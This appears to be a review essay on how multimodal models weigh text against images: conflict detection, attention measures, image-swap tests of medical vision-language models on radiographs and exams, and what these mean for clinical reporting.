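In *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning*, Wu, Kale and Raghunathan (2025) tested whether models point out conflicting evidence, as a careful reader would on seeing "12 miles" in the text and "10" on the sign. They built conflicts from 500 questions about photographs and presented the contradictory evidence as two texts, two images, or a text and an image. GPT-4o judged whether each response mentioned a contradiction.

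Models mentioned the conflict in about 90 percent of cases when both pieces of evidence were text or both were images, but in as few as 3 percent when one was text and the other an image. These two figures must come from different models, because the largest decline the paper reports is 65 percent. But GPT-4o, LLaVA-NeXT and Cambrian all did worse with mixed evidence. The models noticed conflicts between two images about as easily as conflicts between two texts, so weakness with images doesn't explain the decline.

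The standard prompt only asked the question, so a model could detect a conflict and answer without mentioning it. When the researchers told models to report conflicts, or asked directly whether the sources would give the same answer, detection improved but remained lower for mixed evidence, so failure to mention conflicts doesn't fully explain the results. Hua and colleagues' probe could tell from the internal vectors whether picture and caption agreed, which suggests that a model can represent a conflict internally and still not act on it. However, the two studies used different models, and a caption naming the wrong object is an unusually simple conflict.

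Wu, Kale and Raghunathan then increased the model's attention to the source with less influence. They added a constant *ε* to that source's attention scores, which multiplies its weights by *e^ε* before the model rescales all weights to sum to 1. With *ε* = 1, an image that had received 20 percent of the attention would receive about 40 percent. Detection of conflicts between text and image rose by 18 points.

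This shows that attention affects whether a model reports a conflict, but it may not show that the model became better at recognizing one. Every example contained a contradiction, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and a model that always reported a conflict would have scored 100 percent. The same kind of change raised accuracy on two visual reasoning tests by only 1 and 2 points. It also improved detection of conflicts within a single mode, where models relied too much on whichever source came first. Some of what looks like text dominance may therefore be a preference for earlier input.

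### Keeping track of the source

*Source-Modality Monitoring in Vision-Language Models* extends Hua and colleagues' test to whole scenes and 11 models. Its selectivity score counts only answers that describe the image or the caption, and subtracts the share that describe the wrong source from the share that describe the requested one. A model that always describes the requested source scores 1. A model that always describes the image scores 1 on questions about the image and −1 on questions about the caption, for an average of 0.

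Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1, so models can avoid confusing the sources. Several smaller models did much worse, and InstructBLIP-7B scored below 0. All the models in these contradiction studies date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

The models used two kinds of clue to tell the sources apart. Visual and text tokens have very different vectors, and the prompt labels the sources, with special markers around the image and the word "Caption:" before the text. When the researchers removed these labels from three strong models' prompts, the models still reported the image well, but their selectivity for the caption fell to about 0 or below. The caption is only one piece of text in the prompt, which also contains the question. Removing the labels had little effect on Qwen2.5-VL-32B when the question referred to "the text" instead of "the caption".

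The researchers also trained vectors to add at the label positions, and these made Qwen2.5-VL-32B report the wrong source almost every time. The labels therefore causally affect how the model identifies a source.

All these questions name a source and ask for its content. Someone checking an answer usually has a particular fact and needs to know whether it came from the text or the image. A model might do well on these questions and still give the wrong source for a fact in its own answer.

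### What low attention to an image shows

Researchers also try to measure text dominance from attention weights, without creating a conflict. Wu and colleagues, in *When Language Overrules*, define a Modality Dominance Index (MDI):

MDI = (*A*_text / *N*_text) / (*A*_image / *N*_image)

*A* is the total attention from the answer's tokens to a source, and *N* is the number of tokens in that source. In the last two layers of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the index was 33.1, so the average text token received about 33 times as much attention as the average visual token. The image as a whole still received 54.4 percent of the attention because it had far more tokens.

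A model can have a high index and still use the image, because many patches show only sky or blank margin and need little attention. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing 90 percent of the visual tokens while trying to keep the informative ones lowered the late-layer index from 15.6 to 3.5. Accuracy hardly changed, from 33.2 to 33.7 percent.

Wu and colleagues also sorted questions into five equal groups by their index and tested LLaVA-1.5-7B with and without the images. Removing the images lowered accuracy from 30 to 10 percent in the group with the highest index and raised it from 15 to 20 percent in the group with the lowest. They conclude that the model pays too little attention to images when it needs them most. But the drop in the highest group also shows that the model depended on those images, despite the low attention per token. All the reported percentages are multiples of 5, so each group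 may have contained as few as 20 questions. With groups that small, the 20-point drop is only four answers.

Attention weights also leave out the value vectors, and a small weight on a large value vector can have a large effect. Salazar and colleagues found that visual information can also reach the answer through the words of the question. Late layers can therefore use it with little attention on the visual tokens.

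Wu, Kale and Raghunathan's measure of attention includes the value vectors, but they average it over all layers and heads and describe the result as only a proxy. Low attention can suggest where to look for a problem. To test directly whether the answer depends on the image, researchers can change the image or intervene on the attention.

### When following the text is reasonable

If a question is about the world and not about a particular source, the best answer depends on how reliable each source is. Suppose there are two possible answers, a caption is right 95 percent of the time, and a model reads a blurred image correctly 70 percent of the time. If their errors are independent and the two disagree, the caption is right about 89 percent of the time (0.95 × 0.30 compared with 0.05 × 0.70). If the model instead reads a clear image correctly 98 percent of the time, and a hastily written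 note is right only 80 percent of the time, the model's reading is right in about 92 percent of disagreements.

Deng and colleagues found that models tended to follow the text when they were certain of their text-only answer and uncertain of their image-only answer, and to follow the image in the opposite case. They measured certainty by the average probability a model gave to the tokens of its answer. This measures how clearly a source indicates an answer, not whether the source is reliable. A clearly worded error, such as the broccoli on the pizza, can make a model just as certain as a true description would. The same would apply to an erroneous clinical note beside a clear radiograph.

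Training a model to rely less on text can make it less accurate when the text is true. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B further on 1,000 examples, some with false or unrelated text. Its accuracy rose from 50.8 to 82.7 percent on photographs with false descriptions, but fell from 92.8 to 87.0 percent on photographs with true ones. For a set of photographs that all had relevant descriptions, this training would improve overall accuracy only if more than about 15 percent of the descriptions were false.

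## Medical models tested by swapping or removing the image

A model can answer "Is pneumonia present in this chest X-ray?" correctly without using the X-ray. If the answer to most questions in a test is yes, a model that always answers yes will score well. The text in the prompt can also help, since a clinical history of fever and a productive cough makes pneumonia likely, and a radiologist's report may state the diagnosis outright. High accuracy on radiology questions therefore doesn't show that a model used the image. To test whether it did, researchers remove or swap the image and leave the text unchanged.

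### Exam questions without their images

Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, removed the images from NEJM and JAMA, two sets of multiple-choice questions named after medical journals. Each question combines a short case description with one or more medical images.

| Model | NEJM, with image (%) | NEJM, without (%) | JAMA, with image (%) | JAMA, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
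| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

GPT-4o lost 30 points on NEJM and only 1 on JAMA, so the loss depends on the questions as well as the model. Many JAMA descriptions probably contain enough information to answer the question without the image.

The researchers then selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed were impossible to answer without the image. Many ask little more than "What is the diagnosis?" GPT-5 scored 66.3 percent with the images and 37.7 percent without them, while guessing among five options would give 20 percent. The answer options seem to have helped, because GPT-5's score without images fell to 20 percent when the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. The original options may have matched a question in the model's training data,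 or the model may have picked the most common of the five diagnoses.

The results of shuffling the answer options are weaker evidence of such shortcuts. After shuffling, GPT-5 got ten fewer questions right without images but eight more right with them, a gain that Gu and colleagues attribute partly to chance. Chance could explain much of the loss too, although shuffling also lowered the other models' scores without images.

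In a further test, they replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that fitted a wrong option, which made that option the right answer. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent. The researchers see this as a sign that models rely on learned pairings of images and answers. However, if GPT-5 had ignored the images, it would have kept its old answers and scored at most 16.7 percent, the share it first got wrong. It must have switched from the old right answer to the new one on at least 35 percent of the questions, so it made considerable use of the images.

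Felizzi, Riccomi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?*, selected 60 questions from the Italian state exam for doctors that they judged to require the image, and replaced each image with a blank one. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 5.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 8.5 for GPT-5-mini and 27.9 for GPT-4o. Gemini's loss amounts to one or two questions. Either many of the questions could be answered from the text alone, or the models had memorized them, which the researchers didn't check.

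The models also described images they had not received. Given a blank image instead of an electrocardiogram, GPT-5-mini reported a slow rhythm with the atria beating faster than the ventricles, and chose the right diagnosis. A detailed description therefore does not prove that the model used an image.

Felizzi and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's large loss as evidence that it has the strongest visual grounding of the four models, and they recommend such models for tasks that depend on images. But they also report that the loss came largely from refusals to answer. Refusals also explain why GPT-4o answered only 3.4 percent of the 175 questions correctly without images in the test by Gu and colleagues, far below the guessing rate. Refusing is sensible when the image is missing, but it shows only that the model detected this, not how well it uses an image when it has one.

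### What a model answers without a radiograph

Even when a model doesn't refuse, the loss depends on its default answer. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. Most asked whether a radiograph showed a given finding, and 696 asked whether a sentence from a report described the radiograph correctly. In one condition, the researchers replaced every radiograph with the same cat photograph. Gemma-4-26B usually declined to answer, often saying the picture showed no chest. When it did answer a question about a finding, it always said no, as did Qwen3-VL-32B and MedGemma-1.5-4B.

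Suppose a model answers every question about a radiograph correctly when it has the image and answers no when it doesn't. Removing the images lowers its accuracy by 10 points on a test where 90 percent of the correct answers are no, and by 90 points on a test where 90 percent are yes, even though the model depends on the images equally in both tests.

To measure how well a model can score from the question alone, the researchers also ran MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, without any images. It scored 55.3 percent, higher than two models that received the radiographs, LLaVA-Med-7B (47.9) and Mistral-Small-4-119B (46.6). On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8 percent because it answered yes to nearly everything. On 1,400 questions with a more even mix of answers, it scored 46.4 percent.

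The 55.3 percent score excludes 251 questions that the model declined to answer. Counting those as wrong lowers the score to 49.8 percent, which is less than the 52.0 percent a model would get by always answering no. The result is therefore weak evidence of how much medicine MedGemma knows. It does show how poorly the two other systems performed and how much a score depends on the mix of yes and no answers.

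Balanced accuracy corrects for that mix by averaging the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is yes and the accuracy on those whose correct answer is no, so always giving the same answer scores 50 percent. On the 1,976 questions that depended on the radiograph, Gemma-4-26B scored 63.4 percent, and MedGemma-27B without images scored 53.0 percent. Gemma used the radiographs, but with modest success.

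### Clinical text from the wrong patient

A supplied history or report can influence the answer far more than the wording of the question. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026) asked eight models whether 1,000 chest radiographs were normal or abnormal. The radiographs, which were accompanied by clinical text, came from MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of radiographs and their reports. Half were normal and half had one of five abnormalities. The researchers then swapped each text for one from a patient with the opposite diagnosis, did the same with each radiograph, and finally removed the text and the radiograph in turn.

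| Model | Both (%) | Opposite text (%) | Opposite image (%) | Text only (%) | Image only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 18 | 82 | 83 | 67 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 17 | 82 | 83 | 68 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 20 | 78 | 78 | 50 |

In the column for opposite images, the researchers scored answers against the original diagnosis, which now matched only the text. GPT-5's score of 82 percent there means that it followed the text and got the new image wrong in 82 percent of cases. With opposite text, its 18 percent accuracy means that it followed the text 82 percent of the time. GPT-5 therefore agreed with the diagnosis behind the text in 82 or 83 percent of cases whether the image matched the text, contradicted it or was missing. Telling the models to prioritize the image made no meaningful difference.

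GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 and 68 percent on the radiographs alone, so they could get some information from the images. But adding the image to the text didn't improve their scores. Text dominated much more strongly in these models than in GPT-4o when it was given false descriptions of ordinary photographs.

Restrepo and colleagues describe the text inconsistently, as a clinical history in some places and a radiology report in others. A history might mention only breathlessness, while a report usually contains the radiologist's conclusion. Software also extracted the diagnoses used for scoring from the reports. If the models received those reports, they had the source of the answer key, so following the text was bound to score well. If they received only histories, 83 percent is a surprisingly high score.

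The paper also reports that 62 percent of GPT-5's initially correct answers and 66 percent of Gemini 3 Pro's became wrong with opposite text. These figures don't fit the accuracy scores. For GPT-5's accuracy to fall from 83 to 18 percent, at least 78 percent of its correct answers must become wrong, and Gemini's fall requires about 80 percent.

In another experiment, the researchers added up to five older reports that they call irrelevant, such as reports on a knee X-ray or a brain scan. With all five, GPT-5 fell only from 86 to 84 percent, while MedGemma-1.5-4B fell from 85 to 71 percent. However, one of the five was an earlier chest X-ray report that contradicted the current diagnosis. A doctor would consider that relevant, so not all of the loss comes from failing to ignore irrelevant text.

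### The same question with and without a report

In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) measured how much a report reduces the influence of the image. They used 3,199 cases from 293 patients in MIMIC-CXR and asked MedGemma-27B the same 14 questions about each, such as whether the X-ray showed fluid around the lungs. They then replaced only the image with one from another study and checked whether the answer changed. They ran this test both with and without the original report in the prompt.

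Swapping the image changed 4.26 percent of the answers when the model had the report and 20.94 percent when it didn't. The prompt in these tests told the model to answer yes or no. With their original prompt, which lacked this instruction, the researchers read the answer from the model's scores for the two words, and the swap changed 4.70 percent of answers with the report and 17.07 percent without it. Three other models, two from the Qwen3.5 family and one from the LLaVA family, also changed their answers much less often when they had the report.

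A report makes the prompt longer, and the added length alone might make the model rely less on the image. To test this, the researchers asked one question per case and varied the text. Swapping the image changed 10.3 percent of the answers without a report, 8.2 percent with unrelated prose of the same length and 1.4 percent with the full report. When they deleted only the report's sentences about the finding they were asking about, the rate rose to 11.6 percent. So the model mostly relied on the sentences that contained the answer. When those sentences stated the opposite, the model's answers agreed with the original diagnosis only 4.3 percent of the time.

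Warning the model that the report might be wrong and might not describe the image hardly helped. The swap changed 1.5 percent of the answers with the warning and 1.2 percent without it.

The image still had some influence that is not reflected in these percentages. Even with the report, swapping the image moved the logarithm of the odds of "yes" against "no" by more than 0.5 in 32 percent of trials, which means the odds changed by a factor of at least 1.6. Most of these shifts were too small to change the answer. The measurements are only a rough guide, because they used the lowercase words "yes" and "no", to which the model gave very little probability.

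### How often the answer should change

An answer that stays the same after a swap may be correct. In 3,180 of the 3,199 cases, the substitute image came from the same patient, often taken months earlier or later. A patient with an enlarged heart in March probably still has one in August, so a model that reads both images correctly should give the same answer for both. According to the labels, the right answer changed for 9,347 of the 44,786 questions, or 20.9 percent.

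That is almost exactly how often MedGemma changed its answers without the report (20.94 percent), but the match doesn't mean that the model read the images correctly. Let *p* be the share of questions whose right answer changes, *s* the rate at which the model changes its answer to those questions, and *f* the rate at which it changes its answer to the others. Then:

overall rate of change = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

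A perfect reader has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, so its overall rate is 20.9 percent when *p* = 0.209. A model that changes 20.9 percent of its answers at random has the same overall rate.

MedGemma looks more like the random model when its answer changes are compared with the label changes. With the original prompt and no report, it changed 14.9 percent of its answers to questions whose label had changed and 17.7 percent of its answers to the rest. Only 1,388 of its 7,644 changed answers were to questions whose label had changed.

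The labels are unreliable, though, because they come from the reports, and a finding that a report doesn't mention counts as absent. If one report mentions a patient's pacemaker and the next one leaves it out, the label changes although both images show the pacemaker. The researchers also used a separate image classifier to judge whether a finding had changed. Without the report, MedGemma changed 37.4 percent of its answers where the classifier judged that the finding had changed and 12.1 percent where it judged that the finding had not, which suggests that the model did respond to relevant parts of the image.

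The classifier is also unreliable. It scored an image labeled positive above one labeled negative 53 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the finding, and guessing would give 50 percent. It and MedGemma might also react to the same irrelevant feature, such as the patient's position. There is fairly good evidence that MedGemma's answers depended on something in the images, but it is unclear how often they depended on the right feature.

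The result with the report is easier to interpret. If the labels are roughly right, a model that changes only 4.26 percent of its answers must miss about four fifths of the cases where the correct answer changes, even if every change it makes is correct. That is a failure if a doctor wants to know what the new image shows, but it is more defensible if the model has good reason to trust the report. The standard prompt gave no hint that the report might belong to another study.

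A low rate of change also doesn't always mean the model relies on the report. For the question about tubes, pacemakers and other devices, the rate was 11.0 percent with the report and 1.4 percent without it. Without the report, MedGemma answered yes almost every time, so swapping the image rarely changed its answer.

### Choosing the new radiograph by its label

Lotfinia and colleagues measured *s* and *f* separately by replacing each radiograph with one from another patient, once with the same label for the finding and once with the opposite label. A perfect reader would keep all of its answers when the label stayed the same and change all of them when the label was reversed. The table covers only questions that a system had answered correctly with the original radiograph.

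| System | Answers changed, same label (%) | Answers changed, opposite label (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RAD-DINO (classifier that receives only the image) | 17.7 | 59.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 22.3 | 53.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 23.9 | 53.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 25.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 13.6 | 15.0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 |

LLaVA-Med-7B answered yes whatever the image showed. Mistral-Small-4-119B changed some answers, but about equally often after either swap, so its answers depended on the image but not on the finding. The other four systems used the finding or something that tends to accompany it, but kept about half of their answers when the label was reversed. The pattern was the same on CheXpert, a collection from another hospital.

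Sicker patients are more often X-rayed in bed with a portable machine, which produces a different view of the chest. A system could therefore base its answers partly on the view instead of the disease. When the researchers counted only swaps between radiographs with the same view, the difference between the two rates was still 16 to 34 points for the four systems that used the image, compared with 23 to 42 points when they counted all swaps. The view probably explains some, but not most, of these systems' apparent use of the image.

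To test whether the systems used the right part of the image, the researchers covered the region a radiologist had marked as showing the finding. This changed 33.5 percent of MedGemma-1.5-4B's correct answers, 29.8 percent of Gemma's and 17.5 percent of Qwen's. Covering an area of the same size in a far corner changed only 3 to 10 percent.

It is hard to say how often answers should change when the marked region is covered. The researchers gave two radiologists the same covered images and asked them to judge from what remained visible. One changed 38 percent of the answers that had been correct, and the other changed 13 percent. The marked region often didn't contain all the evidence, so an unchanged answer can result from careful reading.

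The systems' confidence did not show which correct answers depended on the marked region. Qwen gave an average probability of 82 percent to the answers that changed when the region was covered and 94 percent to those that didn't. For Gemma, the figures were 98 and almost 100 percent. Part of this gap is expected, because a less confident answer is easier to overturn. But users still cannot take high confidence as a sign that the model relied on the relevant part of the image.

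On a balanced set of 200 radiographs, the two radiologists scored 86 and 82 percent, and the systems scored between 50 and 73 percent. The radiologists had some advantage because their images were sharper. On another set of 80, in which every finding was present, three radiologists scored between 59 and 81 percent, while LLaVA-Med-7B scored 100 percent by always answering yes.

### Image reliance and the answer gap

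These experiments measure whether a model relies on the image, not whether it gives the same answer when identical clinical content arrives as text and as an image. The 16-point gap between GPT-5's scores on text (83 percent) and radiographs (67 percent) may reflect a difference in content, since the text may contain a diagnosis that a reader has to work out from the radiograph.

As with text dominance, a model can rely on one source and still show no answer gap. If LLaVA-Med-7B also answered yes to typed descriptions, its answers would match in both modes even though it did not use the radiographs.

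The simplest way to test a model on the same clinical content as text and as an image would be to give it a report once as typed text and once as a picture of the printed page, and ask the same questions each time. This would test how well the model handles printed medical text, but not how well it reads X-rays. A comparison for X-rays would require radiologists to describe everything in the image that matters for a question, and other radiologists to confirm that they could answer it from the description alone. None of the five studies included either comparison.

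## Consequences for medical reporting

A hospital can give a model the same blood test result as typed values from the laboratory's database, as a scanned letter, or as a screenshot that a doctor pastes into a chat window. If the model's answer changes with the format, what goes into the patient's record may also depend on the format.

### The same clinical content in both forms

*Impact of Attached File Formats on the Performance of ChatGPT-4* (Taira, Itaya and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a matched test. The researchers gave GPT-4 the same 240 questions from the 2023 Japanese nursing exam in five formats, 100 times per format. The median score was 92 percent for both typed questions and text files, 94 percent for PDFs, 87 percent for Word documents and 26 percent for JPG images.

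The researchers conclude that GPT-4 struggles to read text in images, but it may never have received the images. Its 26 percent accuracy is about what guessing among four options would give. The attached files also went through a retrieval tool that searches documents for passages of text, and a JPG contains no stored text to find.

Scores on the typed questions also varied widely. A quarter of the runs scored 64 percent or less, and another quarter scored 94 percent or more. A hospital that tried each format only once could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the format.

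*ChatGPT's diagnostic performance based on textual vs. visual information* (Horiuchi, Tatekawa and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT on 106 bone and joint cases from a radiology journal. ChatGPT received each patient's history with either a written description of the findings or the images. It correctly diagnosed 43 percent of the cases from the descriptions and 8 percent from the images. However, the descriptions came from the journal's published answers, so an expert had already found and described the abnormality. Two radiologists who had to find the abnormalities in the images themselves correctly diagnosed 41 and 53 percent of the cases.

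Han, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Signal, Image, or Symbolic*, compared electrocardiograms (ECGs) given as raw signals, as images and as sequences of symbols. Symbols gave the best results most often across six datasets. But the researchers seem to have trained separate models for the different forms. The comparison helps a developer choose a format, but it doesn't show whether a single trained model would change its answer if the same ECG were given in a different form.

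None of these studies shows how much a current general-purpose model's clinical answers depend on the form of the input. The gaps on arithmetic and general exam questions varied too much between models and tasks to provide an estimate.

### Exam questions with and without images

Many more studies compare medical exam questions that contain images with ones that don't, or remove the images from the questions. Early results were mixed. In *GPT-4 Turbo with Vision fails to outperform text-only GPT-4 Turbo*, the model answered 62 of 139 Japanese radiology board questions correctly with the images, and its text-only version answered 57 correctly without them. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of GPT-based differential diagnostic accuracy*, which covers 2023 to 2025, reports 94 percent accuracy for GPT-4 Turbo with text and 67 percent with images, from a single study. GPT-4o was more accurate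 with images (59.6 percent against 49.4), but the difference was not significant.

Several other studies found large drops in scores on questions with images. In *Enhancing medical education with AI*, seven models averaged 95 percent on radiology questions without images and 65 percent on questions with them. In *Evaluating the performance of DeepSeek-V3, Doubao, ERNIE 4.5 Turbo and iFLYTEK Spark*, three models scored 92 to 95 percent on a Chinese nursing exam and 48 to 61 percent on a separate set of image questions. But the average drop in *KorMedMCQA-V* (2026), which uses the Korean medical licensing exam, was 4.0 points for the 2022 questions and 1.8 for the 2023 ones.

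The questions with images are different from those without, and may cover harder topics or rarer diseases, so these drops don't measure the effect of the mode. Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *JMed48k* how misleading the comparison can be. They tested models on the licensing exams for 11 Japanese health professions, then removed the images from the image questions and asked those questions again. The table gives GPT-5's scores for five professions and the average number of points six proprietary models lost without the images.

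| Exam | GPT-5, questions without images (%) | GPT-5, questions with images (%) | Average loss when images are removed (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 97.9 | 92.3 | 5.7 |
| Dentist | 92.9 | 69.3 | 8.0 |
| Radiological technologist | 96.7 | 68.4 | 27.3 |
| Nurse | 96.2 | 78.4 | 35.3 |
| Public health nurse | 93.3 | 94.4 | 39.8 |

On the public health nurse exam, GPT-5 did slightly better on the image questions, although the models depended heavily on those images. The percentages are consistent with a set of only 36 questions. On the dentist exam, GPT-5 did much worse on the image questions, but removing the images lowered the models' scores only slightly. Either those questions were hard for other reasons or the models got little information from the photographs.

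The type of image explains some of the pattern. Most of the dentist images are clinical photographs, and the question often describes the patient well enough to suggest an answer. The public health images are mostly charts and tables, and the question doesn't repeat their contents.

*Polish Medical Visual Question Answering* (Pokrywka, Grzybowski and Lasik, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 was the only one of the newest models to beat an approximate human reference. The best score on the full set of image questions was 79.0 percent. The models still gained more from the question's text than from the image, and they scored above chance even when they saw only the answer options.

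### How a screenshot could lead to a wrong report

Suppose a doctor pastes in a screenshot of a table with a patient's potassium levels, 4.1 on Monday and 6.1 on Thursday, and asks for a summary. A level of 6.1 is dangerously high. The model might misread the 6 as a 4, or take the value from Monday's column. It might also read 6.1 correctly but answer without comparing it with the normal range. Any of these errors could produce a summary that calls the potassium normal.

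If the model transcribed the table, anyone who checked the transcript could spot a wrong digit or column. Transcribing might also keep the model from omitting the comparison, since Qwen3-VL-8B, working from its own transcripts, solved arithmetic problems that it failed to solve directly from pictures.

Models read some medical printouts very well. In *Coherent Interpretation of Entire Visual Field Test Reports* (Tan, 2025), GPT-4o correctly extracted all the summary measures from 60 single-page reports of a test that maps how well an eye sees across its field of view.

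Graphs seem to be harder. In *A multicenter multifunctional assessment of large language models in pure-tone audiogram interpretation*, eight models interpreted 140 hearing-test reports supplied as pictures. The best one correctly identified the severity of the hearing loss in 67 percent of cases and the type in 54 percent. In *Audiologist-Guided Multimodal AI for Pure-Tone Audiometry and Tympanometry Interpretation and Reporting*, two systems worked from measurements that people had verified. One got all 25 fields right for all 91 patients, and the other did so for 87. This suggests that reading the graph causes much of the difficulty, but the studies also used different models and scored different tasks.

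A model can also base its answer on the wrong part of the screenshot. *Teaching multimodal LLMs to comprehend 12-lead electrocardiographic images* describes a case where GPT-4o identified an abnormal electrical axis of the heart from a number printed on the ECG, apparently without analyzing the waveform. If the machine had printed a wrong number, the model might have repeated it. Erasing the number and asking again would show how much the answer depended on it.

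### How an old report could end up in a new one

Radiologists usually compare a new image with earlier ones, so a drafting system may receive the previous report along with the new radiograph. Suppose the report from March says there is no fluid around the lungs, and the radiograph from August shows fluid. A model that follows the text might write "no fluid, unchanged since March". The next draft could then repeat the August report, so the patient would appear to have had three clear radiographs in a row.

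A drafting system could plausibly copy an outdated finding, because GPT-5 mostly followed the text it was given in tests by Restrepo and colleagues, and MedGemma-27B did the same in tests by Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues. But the models in both experiments answered short questions and didn't write reports, so neither study measures how often such copying would happen.

Adding the image to the report lowered MedGemma's balanced accuracy from 77.0 percent to 71.7 percent. With the image alone, accuracy was 66.5 percent. The answer key came from the reports, so the drop doesn't show that the image misled the model.

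### Checking drafts against the images

Another model could in principle catch a copied sentence by comparing it with the new image. Sun, Jagtiani and colleagues (2026) tested models on a similar task in *RADAR*, using 50 abdominal CT examinations from an emergency department where a trainee writes a preliminary report and a senior radiologist revises it. The researchers turned the revisions into proposed edits. A model had to judge from the scan whether an edit was right, how serious the discrepancy was, and whether the edit was a correction, an addition or a clarification.

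Nearly all the real edits were right, so the researchers added invented wrong ones. Gemini 3 Pro correctly judged at most 69 percent of the edits in this mixed set. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 46 to 53 percent correctly, about the same as the 48 percent it would have scored by calling every edit right.

The composite score counts an edit only if the model gets all three judgments right. Gemini 3 Pro had the best result, 33.9 percent on the mixed set and 39.9 percent on the real edits alone. On the real edits, a program that never saw a scan might score higher by calling every edit a correct addition that concerned a negligible discrepancy. Of the 153 real edits in the test set, 132 were correct, 117 concerned negligible discrepancies and 110 were additions. At least 53 edits must therefore have had all three labels, so the program would score at least about 35 percent. If the labels were independent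 of each other, it would score about 47 percent, higher than any model.

The researchers left out edits that refer to earlier examinations, such as "unchanged since March", because a single scan can't confirm them.

*DrVD-Bench* tests models on the evidence behind a diagnosis as well as the diagnosis itself. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 19 models questions about several kinds of medical image, from simple ones about the type of scan to ones about lesions and diagnoses. OpenAI's o3 scored 86 percent on basic information, 41 percent on lesions and 48 percent on diagnoses. Many other models also did better on diagnoses than on lesions, a pattern the researchers call "overdiagnosis without understanding".

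The scores don't establish this, because the lesion and diagnosis questions used different images and may not have been equally hard. In another part of the benchmark, models answered both kinds of question about the same image. There, all five models in the reported results showed the opposite pattern, doing better on lesions than on diagnoses.

A test with altered images gives better evidence of a problem. Researchers digitally removed lesions from CT scans and asked the models about them. OpenAI's o3 scored 19 percent and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16 percent, both worse than guessing. On CT diagnoses, they scored 52 and 71 percent, respectively. Evidently, these models could often pick the right diagnosis and still fail to notice that a lesion was missing.

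The models also wrote descriptions of images, and even those from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the highest-scoring model, included some that were mostly invented findings. The scoring measures how similar a description is in meaning to a reference caption. This is a poor guide to safety because "fluid around the left lung" and "no fluid around the left lung" are similar sentences with opposite consequences. The benchmark also gives models no patient history, so it doesn't test whether they would copy an earlier report.

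### Whether a radiologist would notice

Drafting systems usually rely on a radiologist to correct the draft. Horiuchi and colleagues provide some indirect evidence about how radiologists use a model's suggestions. Their two radiologists diagnosed all 106 cases alone, then reviewed them again with ChatGPT's diagnoses. The suggestions based on written findings helped each radiologist diagnose six more cases correctly. The suggestions based on images, only 8 percent of which were right, didn't improve either radiologist's accuracy.

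Reviewing a draft differs from the task in this study because the radiologists had already formed an opinion, whereas a reviewer may read a finished draft before forming one. A direct test would be to give radiologists images with drafts that contain known errors and count how many errors they correct. The test should also include a comparison with reports the same radiologists write without a draft, because a draft could help with some findings and distract from others.

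Checking a report's text alone can't replace checking it against the image. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* looked for errors that show in a report's wording. It couldn't test whether the report matched the image, and the radiologists in its comparison didn't have the images either. A fluent report that wrongly says "no fluid" would pass such a check.

### A small gap that affects many answers

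A hospital might test a model on 1,000 clinical questions, each given once as text and once as an image. If the model gets 850 right in both forms, 50 only as text, 30 only as an image and 70 in neither, its accuracy is 90 percent with text and 88 percent with images. The accuracies differ by 2 points, but the model gets 80 questions right in only one form.

Xun and colleagues found a real example of such cancellation, although they compared questions with and without their images. For Hulu-Med 4B, a medical model, adding the images raised accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, because it corrected 8.3 percent of the answers and turned another 8.0 percent from right to wrong.

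The hospital could run both modes on every question and send disagreements to a person. If both modes give the same wrong answer in 40 of the 70 cases where both are wrong, this check would miss those 40 errors.

| Result | Questions | Sent to a person |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both modes | 850 | No |
| Right only as text | 50 | Yes |
| Right only as an image | 30 | Yes |
| Wrong in both, different answers | 30 | Yes |
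| Wrong in both, same answer | 40 | No |

Image mode alone would produce 120 errors. Comparing its answers with those from text mode flags 80 of these errors for human review, along with 30 correct answers. It misses the other 40 because both modes give the same wrong answer. This can happen because they use the same language model, which may lack a fact or have learned a false one.

### Practical checks

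A hospital should test every input format that its staff will use. The test needs many questions to distinguish a real difference between formats from chance. In the invented case, if neither form were better, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 about 3 percent of the time. With only 200 questions, the expected split would be 10 to 6, and chance would produce one at least that uneven almost half the time. The test should also repeat the typed questions as a baseline.

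Sending the model typed values from the hospital's database avoids the screenshot problem, but often the database doesn't have them. At the health system in *A Visual Information Extraction System Using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), 1,204 patients aged 50 or older had a scanned copy of a short cognitive test in 2025, and only 0.5 percent of them had the result in structured fields.

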